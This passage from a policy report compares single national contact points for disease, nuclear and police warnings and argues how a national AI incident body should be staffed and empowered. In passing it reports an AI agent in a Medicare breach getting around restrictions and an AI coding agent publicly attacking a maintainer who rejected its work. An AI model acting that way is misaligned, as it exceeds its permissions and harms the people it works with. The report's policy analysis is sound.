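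This exception exists because no single person can see the whole danger. A developer may know that its model has just given a user instructions for making a pathogen, but not what the user did next. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that by the time someone confirms the harm, it may be too late to prevent more.

The fourth criterion covers harm that looks small when each case is judged alone. At the peak of one wave, people were using the chatbot Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. One image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but Gomez and colleagues judge the whole wave as one incident and escalate it. A central body has an advantage here because it can keep a single list of past incidents, while six agencies that each see one case may each file it as minor.

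Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. They escalated five, sent alerts for two and discarded three. The five included a Chinese-linked spying campaign that used Claude. One of the alerts was about an AI coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. This shows a drawback of putting AI's role first. Truby's emergency contact points would also cover cases where officials only suspect AI, so Truby would probably want a warning to go out before anyone was sure.

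The Medicare breach easily meets the first two criteria, but the third is harder to judge. If an agent getting around restrictions counts as a loss of developer control, Australia should have escalated at once. If it doesn't, the harm was too small for escalation, and the breach would probably merit an alert as a near miss, since the same model could try this on another country's website. The treatment of the coding agent suggests an alert. Officials could agree on the facts and still choose differently, so governments would need to define "loss of control" before relying on the criteria.

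The test of the criteria was also fairly easy, because the people who designed them applied them themselves, and to only ten cases. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that others might have judged some of the cases differently. The severity scale worked badly for psychological harm, and the criteria suit sudden events better than continuing problems. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That harm constantly crosses borders, so under the criteria it would require an international response every day. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an unusual rise instead. Governments need good data from the companies to do that, and a duty officer on call at night would make little difference.

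### What the body would need

The Medicare case suggests that a government could help the body most by legally requiring companies to report to it. If OpenAI had been required to report within 48 hours of finding the breach (the longest period in the rapid response network proposed in Just Security), Australia would have known by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. Better handling of the email would have saved about four days.

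Gomez and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their ten incidents. For most kinds of AI incident, the developer is almost the only one to see the early signs and has the least reason to report them. They call this detection asymmetry. They also find gaps in existing laws. The EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, mostly require companies to report only after harm has happened. Such a rule might not have covered the Medicare breach at all.

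A reporting law has to specify when the reporting period starts. If it starts when a company confirms an incident, the company can delay its report by taking longer to confirm. If it starts at the first suspicion, the national body will receive many false alarms and may struggle to keep up. One compromise is to require a short first notice, followed by a full account. OpenAI's policy has a similar process, called the "Slow Track", for incidents that affect other organisations. OpenAI says it intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible in these cases.

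Punishment can also discourage reporting. A review led by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet produced 18 recommendations, which the government accepted in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of them. Officials are to consider mandatory reporting with a time limit, and a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. A company that reports an incident promptly could be giving prosecutors evidence against it. Officials are therefore also to look at protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. The recommendations don't yet create a duty to report or set a date for one, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

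The body would also need someone on duty at all times. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes at least five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and sick leave. A large country could easily staff this, but it could take every AI specialist in a small country's government, which strengthens the case for a regional office.

The person on duty must be able to tell a real warning from a hoax, or reach someone who can. Services Australia needed specialists to confirm a fault that OpenAI had already described to it. Judging what a frontier model might do next takes different, scarcer skills. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to the government's plans by asking, "Where are those people?" The government wants its AI Safety Institute to test models and a new regulator to enforce the rules. This would put the technical skill and the legal power in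 different offices, which would need a fast way to work together.

Some warnings depend on secret information. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Russian influence campaigns that used AI to produce fake news articles. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent media auditors identified the campaigns, and data from the AI companies would not have revealed the pattern. A national body therefore needs staff with security clearance and a secure line to the intelligence services. Secrecy also makes it harder for the body to share what it learns, because it may know that a foreign hospital is in danger but not be allowed to explain how. It could agree in advance with the intelligence services on a short warning format that gives the steps to take and leaves out the source.

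Finally, the body needs permission to send warnings before every senior official has reviewed them. Services Australia decided on a Wednesday to brief the minister's office at a regular meeting the next day. Officials then wrote a detailed brief, which had to go through the agency's clearance process, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on Saturday. Ministers could give the body standing permission to send some warnings abroad first and brief them afterwards. It would be sensible to start with the dangers in the third criterion, such as a leak of a model's weights, because waiting for a minister could do more harm than a false alarm.

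## Have single contact points made international warnings faster?

For decades, governments have used single national contact points to warn each other of disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents, and to pass on police requests. The best evidence comes from disease outbreaks, because there have been hundreds of them and researchers have measured how long the news took to get out. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to study this way, and police forces publish little about how quickly they answer each other.

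### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations require almost every country to watch for outbreaks and report the dangerous ones to the World Health Organization (WHO). Until 2007, they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require China to report SARS, a new and often fatal pneumonia, when it appeared in the south of the country in late 2002. The first reports came more than two months after the first cases were discovered, when over 300 people in China had caught the disease, according to Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*.

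In 2005, governments agreed on new regulations that took effect in June 2007. They cover any event that might become an international health emergency, including chemical and radiation accidents. Each country must have a National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. By 2012, all but one of the countries bound by the rules had set one up, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* (Hardiman, 2012).

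A warning usually starts with a doctor or laboratory that reports something odd to local officials, who tell the national health authorities. The country then has 48 hours to assess an urgent report. Officials ask whether the event has a serious effect on health, is unusual, could spread abroad, or might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. WHO can then post the details on a secure website that every other focal point can read. By December 2011, the site carried 24 events reported by the United States, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. Half were linked to influenza, and the rest included contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill.

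These deadlines start only once someone has noticed the problem. A country that takes three weeks to spot an outbreak can still meet them.

WHO can follow up on a news story or a doctor's message without waiting for a focal point to report the event. It can ask the focal point whether the information is true and expect a first reply within 24 hours.

### What the focal points say

In late 2019, just before COVID-19, researchers working with WHO invited all 196 countries then bound by the regulations to answer a survey about their focal points, and 121 (62%) replied (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021, *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*). Nearly all respondents knew whom to contact at WHO and felt able to discuss an outbreak with them. About three quarters also contacted focal points in other countries at least sometimes, which suggests that a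 network of named offices is useful even when there is nothing to report to WHO.

Most of the problems were domestic. Only 55% thought that most or all of the relevant officials in other ministries knew how and when to deal with the focal point. More than 35% needed officials in other ministries or agencies to clear a notification before it went to WHO. Over 10% of the countries had no system to ensure that WHO could reach the focal point at all times.

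The survey also asked what affected how promptly they notified WHO.

| Factor | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Concern about how WHO would use the information | 53% |
| Uncertainty about how to report | 53% |
| Concern about confidentiality | 45% |
| Lack of authority to notify WHO | 41% |
| Political challenges | 41% |
| Possible damage to the country's image | 40% |
| Too little money | 34% |
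| Possible damage to tourism or trade | 33% |
| Too few staff | 31% |
| Weak surveillance | 31% |

More respondents worried about what would happen to their information than about money or staff, so a bigger budget would solve only part of the problem.

Of the officials asked how long a notification usually took once they had decided an event was notifiable, 69% said 24 to 48 hours and 28% said 48 to 72 hours. The limit is 24 hours from assessment, so much of this reporting was probably late. The real delays may be longer, because the officials were estimating their own compliance.

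The same research team interviewed 25 focal points for *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021). It describes a clearance process in which one ministry may check whether the facts are right while another considers what harm the notification could do to the country. Many of the people whose approval the focal point needs don't know the regulations. Staff turnover makes this worse, because a new official has to learn both the rules and whom to call in each ministry.

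Most focal points are thus only contact points, with no power to make another ministry hurry.

Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that countries deliberately broke the rules, but this is weak reassurance because an official is unlikely to tell researchers commissioned by WHO that the government hid an outbreak. In the survey, 5% of respondents admitted that they had once decided not to notify WHO of a possible emergency. Most of their reasons were innocent, such as a local outbreak with no risk of spreading, but one wrote, "maybe fear of its impact".

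### Did news of outbreaks travel faster?

Kluberg and colleagues studied 347 outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 listed in WHO's public bulletins, leaving out seasonal diseases and single cases. They searched for the dates when each outbreak began, was discovered and became public. Half of the outbreaks were discovered within 20 days of starting, and half became public within 32.

Outbreaks were discovered faster after the new regulations took effect in June 2007. On any given day, an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered than before (a hazard ratio of 1.84). Kluberg and colleagues call this an 84% reduction in delay, but if that daily chance stayed constant during an outbreak, the average delay would have fallen by about 46%. Before the change, an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days, and afterwards none did.

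The regulations may not have caused much of the improvement. When Kluberg and colleagues repeated the calculation with other dividing years, they found the biggest improvement around June 2005, two years before any country had to follow the new rules. Some countries may have prepared early. But SARS had frightened governments into improving their surveillance, and the spread of the internet let outsiders find outbreaks in local news.

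Public communication, which is closer to a focal point's job, hardly improved. The hazard ratio was 1.18, with enough uncertainty that there may have been no change. If focal points had been the main reason for the progress, communication should have improved more than detection, because focal points can do little to help a village clinic recognise a new disease but should help once officials in the capital know about it.

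The study can't show whether focal points made warnings faster, because Kluberg and colleagues measured the first public report from any source, and a focal point's notice to WHO is confidential. Private warnings could have become much faster without showing up in their data. The sample also includes only outbreaks that WHO eventually published, so it leaves out any that a government hid completely.

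Some long delays came from failures to recognise a disease rather than from reporting. The first cases of Middle East respiratory syndrome stayed unannounced for about three months because no laboratory had identified the virus. In Guinea, doctors didn't recognise the first Ebola cases of the West African epidemic, and the disease reached the capital before control measures began. In 2006, before the new rules took effect, *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* warned about unfamiliar germs and the limited surveillance budgets of poorer countries.

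### COVID-19 and the new national authority

China had a focal point when COVID-19 began, but WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019, when its office in China noticed a statement about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for details the next day, and they replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit. The virus's genome became public on 11 January, although the Associated Press later reported that government laboratories had decoded it more than a week earlier.

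Two reviews in 2021 criticised the system. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. Another committee examined how the regulations had worked. Its chair, quoted by Packer and colleagues, said of the focal points that "their limited authority and status often lead to delays in notification". He also noted that responding to an outbreak involves coordinating many ministries, which is outside a focal point's narrow mandate.

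Governments changed the regulations in June 2024 partly for this reason. Each country must now also have a National IHR Authority to coordinate how the country carries out the regulations. This can be the existing focal point or a separate office. According to Resolve to Save Lives' *Transforming the 2024 amendments to WHO's International Health Regulations*, the changes were meant to deal with poor cooperation between ministries, limited access to information systems, and too little authority to report to WHO. Focal points had described much the same problems in 2019.

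Countries had found that a contact point wasn't enough, so they added an authority that is closer to a coordinating body, in the terms used for AI bodies. The regulations let each country decide how much power the new authority has. If a finance minister can still delay a notification to protect the tourist season, having the authority won't make the warning any faster.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, a presentation from after December 2025, shows them in force for 184 of 197 countries. The other 13 were Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Iran, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the Philippines, Slovakia and the United States. Some of these may not have refused permanently. *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* reports 11 outright rejections, and some governments need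 parliamentary approval for such changes first.

The United States had helped to start the reform. According to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, the country proposed revisions with forty others more than two years before the vote, and backed the result in 2024. The Trump administration rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025. In *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), HHS, the American health department, claimed that they would let WHO order lockdowns around the world. That claim is hard to reconcile with the German Federal Ministry of Health's statement that WHO's emergency recommendations remain non-binding. In a fuller statement, HHS also objected to vague wording and to WHO's vulnerability to political influence, especially from China.

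These complaints are mostly about WHO, and the United States could still set up a strong coordinating office. But governments had packaged a domestic reform with changes to WHO's role, so a country that disliked one had reason to reject both. Supporters of national AI bodies might avoid this problem if each country could create its body without first joining a treaty.

Nobody can say yet whether the new authorities have made warnings faster, because they have existed for only about a year. A committee of member countries, set up to help them apply the regulations, was scheduled to hold its first meeting from 31 August to 2 September 2026. Its draft terms of reference, quoted in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight* (Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar, 2026), include sharing advice on the laws that give national authorities their powers. The draft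 describes a forum where countries learn from each other, so a country that reports late would at most face questions from its peers.

### Nuclear accidents

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1.23 am on Saturday 26 April 1986. On Monday morning, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes first looked for a leak in their own plant, then worked out from the wind that the radiation had come from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident, then made a short announcement on television that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion. Meanwhile, people in neighbouring countries had no advice on whether to keep children indoors or stop drinking fresh milk.

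Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of the Chernobyl accident. It applies when a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The country where the accident happens must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then send further information, such as the weather and the likely course of the release. Each member names a contact point that is always available, and the IAEA has one too. The convention sets no deadline in hours for notification, and countries can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

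In practice, a national duty officer alerts the IAEA's emergency centre, which checks that the message is genuine and passes it on. Since 2011, countries have also been able to post reports on a secure IAEA website.

There have been too few serious accidents to compare average warning speeds before and after 1986, but some cases show how the arrangement can work. In June 2008, coolant leaked inside Slovenia's Krško nuclear plant, though nothing escaped into the environment. Slovenia alerted the European Commission the same afternoon through the EU's parallel warning system, and the Commission told all member states within hours. Slovenia also notified its neighbours quickly, but it mistakenly used a form marked as an exercise, which annoyed the Austrian government.

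Japan could not have hidden the Fukushima accident in March 2011, which followed an earthquake and tsunami seen around the world. Even so, communication with Japan's official contact point was difficult at first, according to the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident. It improved after the agency's director general went to Japan and the agency stationed liaison officers in Tokyo. Staff at a contact point can only pass on what people at the reactor know and have time to tell them, and in the first days even the prime minister struggled to find out what was happening.

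The IAEA runs regular exercises to find such weaknesses. In the simplest, it sends a test message to see who answers. The largest simulate a severe accident over a day or more, and more than 70 countries took part in the 2021 and 2025 exercises. A failed test can reveal an outdated phone number or untrained night staff before a real accident does. But a government loses nothing by reporting an imaginary accident, so exercises can't show whether it would admit to a real one.

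In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that doesn't occur in nature. No country reported a release, even though every contact point was in place and the IAEA asked governments in the region for information. French and German specialists traced the cloud to the southern Urals area of Russia. In 2019, a large international group of scientists concluded that it had probably come from Mayak, a plant there that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied it. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were far too small to hurt anyone, so Russia may have had no legal duty to notify other countries.

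### Police

The International Criminal Police Organization, Interpol, helps police forces in 196 countries exchange information, but its officers cannot arrest anyone. A detective who wanted information from abroad once had to find the right foreign force or go through diplomats, which could take weeks. Interpol's predecessor agreed in 1927 that each member should have a central office for such requests, and Interpol's 1956 constitution required one. Each country appoints a single National Central Bureau, which deals with its own police, the other bureaus and Interpol's headquarters in Lyon.

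If police in Peru want to know whether a suspect has a record in Poland, they ask the bureau in Lima, which asks the bureau in Warsaw, which asks the Polish police. Since 2003, the bureaus have done this over a secure 24-hour network. A bureau can also ask headquarters to publish a Red Notice, a request for police everywhere to find someone and, where their law permits, arrest the person until a court can consider extradition. It can make a quicker, less formal request by sending a diffusion directly to the countries it chooses.

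Interpol's national bureaus have made it easier to send requests. New Red Notices rose from a few thousand a year in the mid-2000s to more than 13,000 in 2018, after Interpol let the bureaus draft them online. The increase shows that police use the system more, but it doesn't prove that they catch suspects sooner.

The evidence is better for letting officers skip the bureau. Border guards in many countries can now search Interpol's databases of wanted people and stolen passports themselves, checking a traveller in seconds without asking a colleague in the capital. The economists Javier Gardeazabal and Todd Sandler estimated in 2015 that countries using this system had about 0.5 fewer international terrorist attacks a year per 100 million people than they would have had without it. A national AI body could likewise share a list of known faults directly with hospitals and cyber agencies, and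 keep its own staff for cases that need judgement.

Making a channel easy to use also makes it easy to misuse. Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political, military, religious or racial matters, but some governments have used its notices to pursue dissidents and business opponents abroad. In November 2018, Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled Bahrain and received refugee status in Australia, while he was on his honeymoon in Bangkok. Bahrain had obtained a Red Notice against him, in breach of Interpol's policy on refugees.

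Australia's bureau, part of the federal police, saw the notice and told Thailand that al-Araibi was on his way. Australia's border agency knew he was a refugee but had failed to tell the police, and the agency's commissioner later blamed human error. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, yet al-Araibi spent 76 days in detention. The bureau passed on the message promptly, as a contact point is supposed to, but someone needed to check with the border agency first.

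Interpol has added checks since the worst abuses became known. A team at headquarters has reviewed notices since 2016, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Interpol stopped the Russian bureau from sending diffusions directly to other countries. These checks make the messages more trustworthy but slow them down. An AI warning system could face the same trade-off if a government sent false alarms to get a foreign competitor's model suspended.

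### When a government would rather say nothing

In all three systems, a contact point seems to speed up messages that a government wants to send but do little when the government prefers to stay silent. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* similarly distinguishes a country's capacity to detect and report an outbreak internally from its willingness to tell the rest of the world.

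The outbreak data allow a rough test. Kluberg and colleagues sorted outbreaks by how democratic the country was. Subtracting the typical time to discovery from the typical time to a public report suggests how long the news stayed private.

| Type of government | Median days to discovery | Median days to public report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most democratic | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| Fairly democratic | 23.5 | 32 | 8.5 |
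| Fairly undemocratic | 35 | 47 | 12 |
| Least democratic | 10 | 32.5 | 22.5 |

The least democratic countries discovered outbreaks fastest but had the longest delay before the public heard about them, as one would expect if their main problem were unwillingness to disclose outbreaks. This doesn't prove that explanation, because the delay is calculated as the difference between two medians, which is a crude measure, and the groups had different diseases and laboratories. Kluberg and colleagues saw no clear trend across types of government.

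South Africa's experience in November 2021 helps explain why a government might hesitate to report a health threat. Its scientists found the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and the country told WHO on 24 November. Within two days, Britain, the EU and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that the world was punishing it for good science. The regulations ask countries to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but a government deciding whether to report can't be sure that others will comply.

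However, willing governments can also be slow. Most of the focal points in the survey were trying to follow the rules, but clearance still delayed them. There is also no sharp line between a slow government and a silent one. If a trade ministry asks for one more laboratory test because it fears for exports, the warning arrives late even though nobody has decided to hide anything. A body with the power to set deadlines could help in such a case, though it couldn't overrule a prime minister who wanted to keep the outbreak secret.

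A contact point can also make it harder for a government to stay silent when outsiders already suspect something. WHO had an official route for asking China about Wuhan and a rule that required a quick reply, and it got an answer within days. The reply was late and incomplete, but Sweden had weaker means of getting an answer in 1986. This depends on someone outside the government noticing first. Only a third of the first public reports in Kluberg and colleagues' study came from WHO. Many of the others came from doctors' mailing lists and local news, and in the nuclear cases radiation monitors alerted outsiders.

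Other countries can detect radiation that drifts over their borders or disease that travellers bring in, but often only the developer can see the early signs of an AI incident. If the developer and its government both kept quiet, a foreign AI body might not know there was anything to ask about.

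## When does a single national authority become the bottleneck?

A single national authority becomes a bottleneck when it has to investigate, decide or enforce and no other office may do that work. Each case takes much longer than it would for a contact point that only passes messages on, so other cases wait. Governments have given single authorities this role in data protection and in handling foreign requests for evidence, and long queues have built up in both. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a different problem, because many of its national authorities lack the laws they need to do their job.

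### How a queue grows

Suppose a national AI body can deal with 10 cases a week on average, and 9 arrive. It can keep up, but a queue still forms, because some weeks bring more cases than others and some cases take longer. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is:

average time in weeks = 1 / (weekly capacity − weekly arrivals)

| Cases arriving each week | Average time to completion | Average number of open cases |
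|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 days | 1 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |

When arrivals rise from 9 to 9.9, a 10% increase in workload, the delay becomes ten times as long. An office that seems to be coping can therefore fall badly behind after a small increase in work.

The formula holds only if cases arrive at random and independently of each other, and if the time each one takes also varies randomly, with many short cases and a few very long ones. One team must take cases in order from a single queue, and the averages must stay the same long enough for the queue to settle.

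A real AI body would deal with urgent warnings first, so they would wait less than the formula suggests and routine cases would wait longer. AI incidents may also arrive in clusters, because many countries use the same few models, and clusters make queues longer. If 12 cases arrive each week, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog keeps growing by two cases a week, or about 100 a year.

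Merging two offices can shorten delays if the new office keeps their combined capacity. If each office can handle 5 cases a week and receives 4.5, a case takes two weeks on average. If they become one team that works twice as fast, the average falls to one week, because staff no longer sit idle in one office while cases pile up in the other. But if the government transfers all 9 weekly cases and only enough staff to handle 9.1 a week, the average rises to ten weeks.

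### Ireland and the one-stop shop

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people rights over the information that organisations hold about them. Under its "one-stop shop" system, a company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main European base. Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and many other technology companies have that base in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads a large share of the most important cases.

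The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes an example of this. Someone who had tried to register with Cubic Telecom asked the company for a copy of their data. A support contractor mistook this for a deletion request and erased much of the data. The person complained to the authority in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which passed the complaint to the Irish commission. In July 2025, the commission found that the company had broken the law and reprimanded it.

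Before the lead authority can decide a case like this, it has to show a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by vote, normally within one or two months. The GDPR sets no deadline for the investigation that comes first and only requires the lead authority to produce a draft "without delay".

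In 2025, more work arrived in Dublin than left.

| Type of work, 2025 | Received | Concluded |
|---|---|---|
| All new cases, including requests for advice | 16,160 | 11,734 |
| Complaints that needed formal handling | 3,385 | 2,569 |
| Cross-border complaints led by Ireland | 315 | 208 |

New cases rose by 45% in a year, while the authority's funding rose by less than 4%, to €29.12 million. The authority noticed that many people were writing their complaints with AI tools, which made the paperwork longer and more complicated. A national AI body that invites reports from the public should expect the same.

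Ireland's data protection authority has led 1,927 cross-border complaints since 2018 and concluded 79% of them. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Agrees on GDPR Cross Border Enforcement Reform* gives the same percentage for the period up to September 2023, so the authority has roughly kept pace with new complaints since then but has not caught up. At its 2025 rate, it would need about two years to conclude the 408 complaints open at the end of that year, even if no more arrived. It closes most complaints by getting the two sides to settle. Of the 208 it concluded in 2025, 163 were settled and six ended in a formal decision.

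The Data Protection Commission's formal investigations can take far longer. In 2018, someone asked Meta for information from its databases that users couldn't get through its automatic tools. Meta refused, and the commission opened an inquiry. It issued a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, about seven years after the request, and Meta challenged the draft in court two months later.

ComplexDiscovery partly blames translation and differing national procedures for the delays, but some purely Irish cases have been just as slow. In October 2019, the Irish authority began investigating a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. It completed its inquiry reports in March 2021 but did not issue a draft decision until December 2025. No foreign authority had to agree to that draft, so the delay must have had a domestic cause, such as too few staff or low priority.

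### Is the lead authority too lenient?

A country that hosts large companies depends on them for jobs and taxes, and critics suspect that Ireland has been gentle with them for this reason. In May 2021, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly.

The critics' best evidence comes from cases in which the other authorities objected. Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for not telling people clearly how it used their data. After the Board intervened, Ireland fined the company €225 million. In a later case about Facebook sending Europeans' data to the United States, Ireland wanted to order the company to stop but not to fine it. The Board insisted on a fine, which Ireland set at €1.2 billion in May 2023.

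These cases show why a lead authority needs someone able to overrule it, but they don't prove favouritism. An authority may propose a smaller penalty because it expects to have to defend it in court, and Ireland's courts hear the companies' appeals. Ireland accepted the Board's power to raise fines but went to court when the Board told it to widen its investigation of Meta's use of data. The EU's General Court ruled against Ireland in January 2025, more than two years after the Board's decision.

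Ireland's authority rejects the criticism. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) quotes its complaint to the government about an "(unfair) narrative of recent years". The authority also compared its resources with the European Commission's. It had 280 staff and €29.4 million for all its work, while the European Commission had 270 staff and €55 million for a single law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act.

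It has also imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, including €530 million against TikTok in 2025 for sending users' data to China. But it can't collect a fine until an Irish court confirms it, and TikTok has appealed. In 2025, the authority collected one fine, of €125,000, from a public education body in Dublin. The total therefore shows that the authority is now willing to impose heavy fines, but not that the companies have paid them.

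AI development is concentrated in even fewer countries. If every government had to send its questions about American models to one American body, that body would be in much the same position as the Irish authority. CAISI, the obvious candidate, has a small budget. A country with an efficient AI body could still have to wait for an answer from Washington, and might wonder whether the answer favoured American companies.

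### Waiting for evidence from abroad

Police usually can't order a foreign company to hand over a suspect's emails. The traditional solution is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain the evidence. Many treaties, including the UN's 2000 convention on organised crime, require each country to name a central authority to handle these requests. The authority can carry out a request itself or pass it to the right prosecutor or court.

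Suppose a British detective wants emails held by an American company. The British central authority sends a request to the US Justice Department, whose lawyers check that it meets American legal standards. If British officials haven't explained clearly enough why the emails are likely to contain evidence of a crime, the lawyers send the request back for more detail. Once the lawyers are satisfied, an American prosecutor asks a judge for a warrant and serves it on the company. The Justice Department then reviews the emails and sends them to Britain.

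In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that requests to the United States took about 10 months on average. A year later, the Council of Europe's cybercrime committee found that waits of 6 to 24 months were normal among its members, and that police often abandoned requests and the investigations that depended on them. The European Commission was still using a 10-month average in 2018. These estimates are too old to show how long a request takes now, but the delays explain why governments began to look for other routes.

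The American office had much the same problem as Ireland's. In 2014, the Justice Department told Congress that foreign requests had risen by nearly 60% over a decade and that requests for computer records had increased tenfold, while its staff and technology had not kept up. Most of the world's popular email and social media companies were American, so police in other countries depended on one office in Washington.

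Governments have since created several ways around the central authorities. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention already had a partial solution, a network of contact points available at all hours. Through them, a country can ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request. This stops a company from deleting the evidence, but the requesting country still needs the formal request to obtain it.

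A 2018 American law, the CLOUD Act, went further by allowing agreements under which police in one country can send orders directly to companies in the other. The first agreement, with Britain, took effect in October 2022. By October 2024, British authorities had sent American companies about 20,000 orders, according to the US Justice Department, while American authorities had sent British companies 63. Nearly all the British orders were for live interception, which the old treaties did little to provide. The agreement therefore probably did more to allow new kinds of request than to reduce the backlog of requests under those treaties.

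The EU has also reduced the role of central authorities in two steps. Under the European Investigation Order, agreed in 2014, a judge or prosecutor in one member state can send an order directly to a counterpart in another, who normally has up to 120 days to decide on it and carry it out. A 2023 regulation on electronic evidence, which applies from 18 August 2026, lets judges and prosecutors order data directly from an internet company. The company has 10 days to reply, or 8 hours in an emergency.

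Going round a central authority also removes a safeguard. The authority's lawyers can refuse a request that looks politically motivated, whereas a company may not know enough about a foreign case to object. To keep this safeguard for the most sensitive data, such as the contents of messages, the EU usually requires the police to notify the authority in the country where the company is based. That authority has 10 days to object. If it does nothing, the company hands over the data, so a backlog at the authority doesn't hold up the request. In an emergency, the company replies within 8 hours and the authority can object afterwards, in which case the police may have to delete what they received.

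### Chemical weapons authorities without laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production and use of chemical weapons. Article VII requires each member to name a National Authority, an office that deals with other members and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The National Authority's duties usually include gathering information about chemicals that could be turned into weapons, reporting it to the OPCW, and helping inspectors visit factories.

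An office needs legal backing to do this well. If a trader exports a restricted chemical and no law makes the trader report it, the National Authority can only ask for the information. The OPCW therefore tracks whether members have passed a basic set of laws, which must define the banned weapons, control dangerous chemicals, punish violations, and apply to the country's citizens abroad.

By July 2025, all 193 members except Somalia had named a National Authority, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Far fewer had passed all the basic laws.

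| Countries whose laws cover | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All the basic requirements | 107 | 130 |
| Some of them | 35 | 36 |
| None, or none reported | 47 | 27 |

Only 23 more countries reached the full standard in those 12 years. At that pace, the remaining 63 would take about 33 more years. All 23 members in Eastern Europe have complete laws, compared with 25 of 52 in Africa.

The gap is somewhat less alarming than it looks, because 153 countries have fully prohibited the weapons themselves and most of the others have at least draft laws. The figures also depend on what governments report. Only nine of the 27 countries in the last row answered the OPCW's latest request for information, so a few may have laws the OPCW doesn't know about.

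Countries have also been slow to update their laws. In 2019, the convention's members agreed to add new groups of chemicals, including Novichok nerve agents, to its strictest list. The change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, 82 countries had implemented it, and another 12 had confirmed they were working on it. The other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. An AI law that listed particular model types or capabilities would probably need updating more often than a law that listed chemicals.

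The OPCW gives several reasons for the delays. Some governments have more urgent problems, and in others an election replaces the ministers who understood the draft. Officials also leave without passing on what they know. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia abandoned their earlier drafts and plan to start again.

Some National Authorities don't fully know their own country's laws, because ministries don't tell them about changes. Health focal points reported a similar problem. Naming an office doesn't solve it, because ministries also need a reason to keep the office informed, such as a legal duty or a regular meeting that ministry officials have to attend.

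A government can designate an office as its national AI body by sending a letter, but giving that office legal powers requires a law, which takes parliamentary time and may annoy an industry. A campaign for national AI bodies could therefore quickly win nearly universal agreement even if few of those bodies had any power. A fairer measure than the number of bodies would be how many can legally require a developer to answer questions or stop a service.

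A law is no guarantee either if the government itself is the danger. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and set up a National Authority, but OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. It is also hard to tell how much difference a National Authority makes, because almost every member has one.

### Designing an AI body that keeps up

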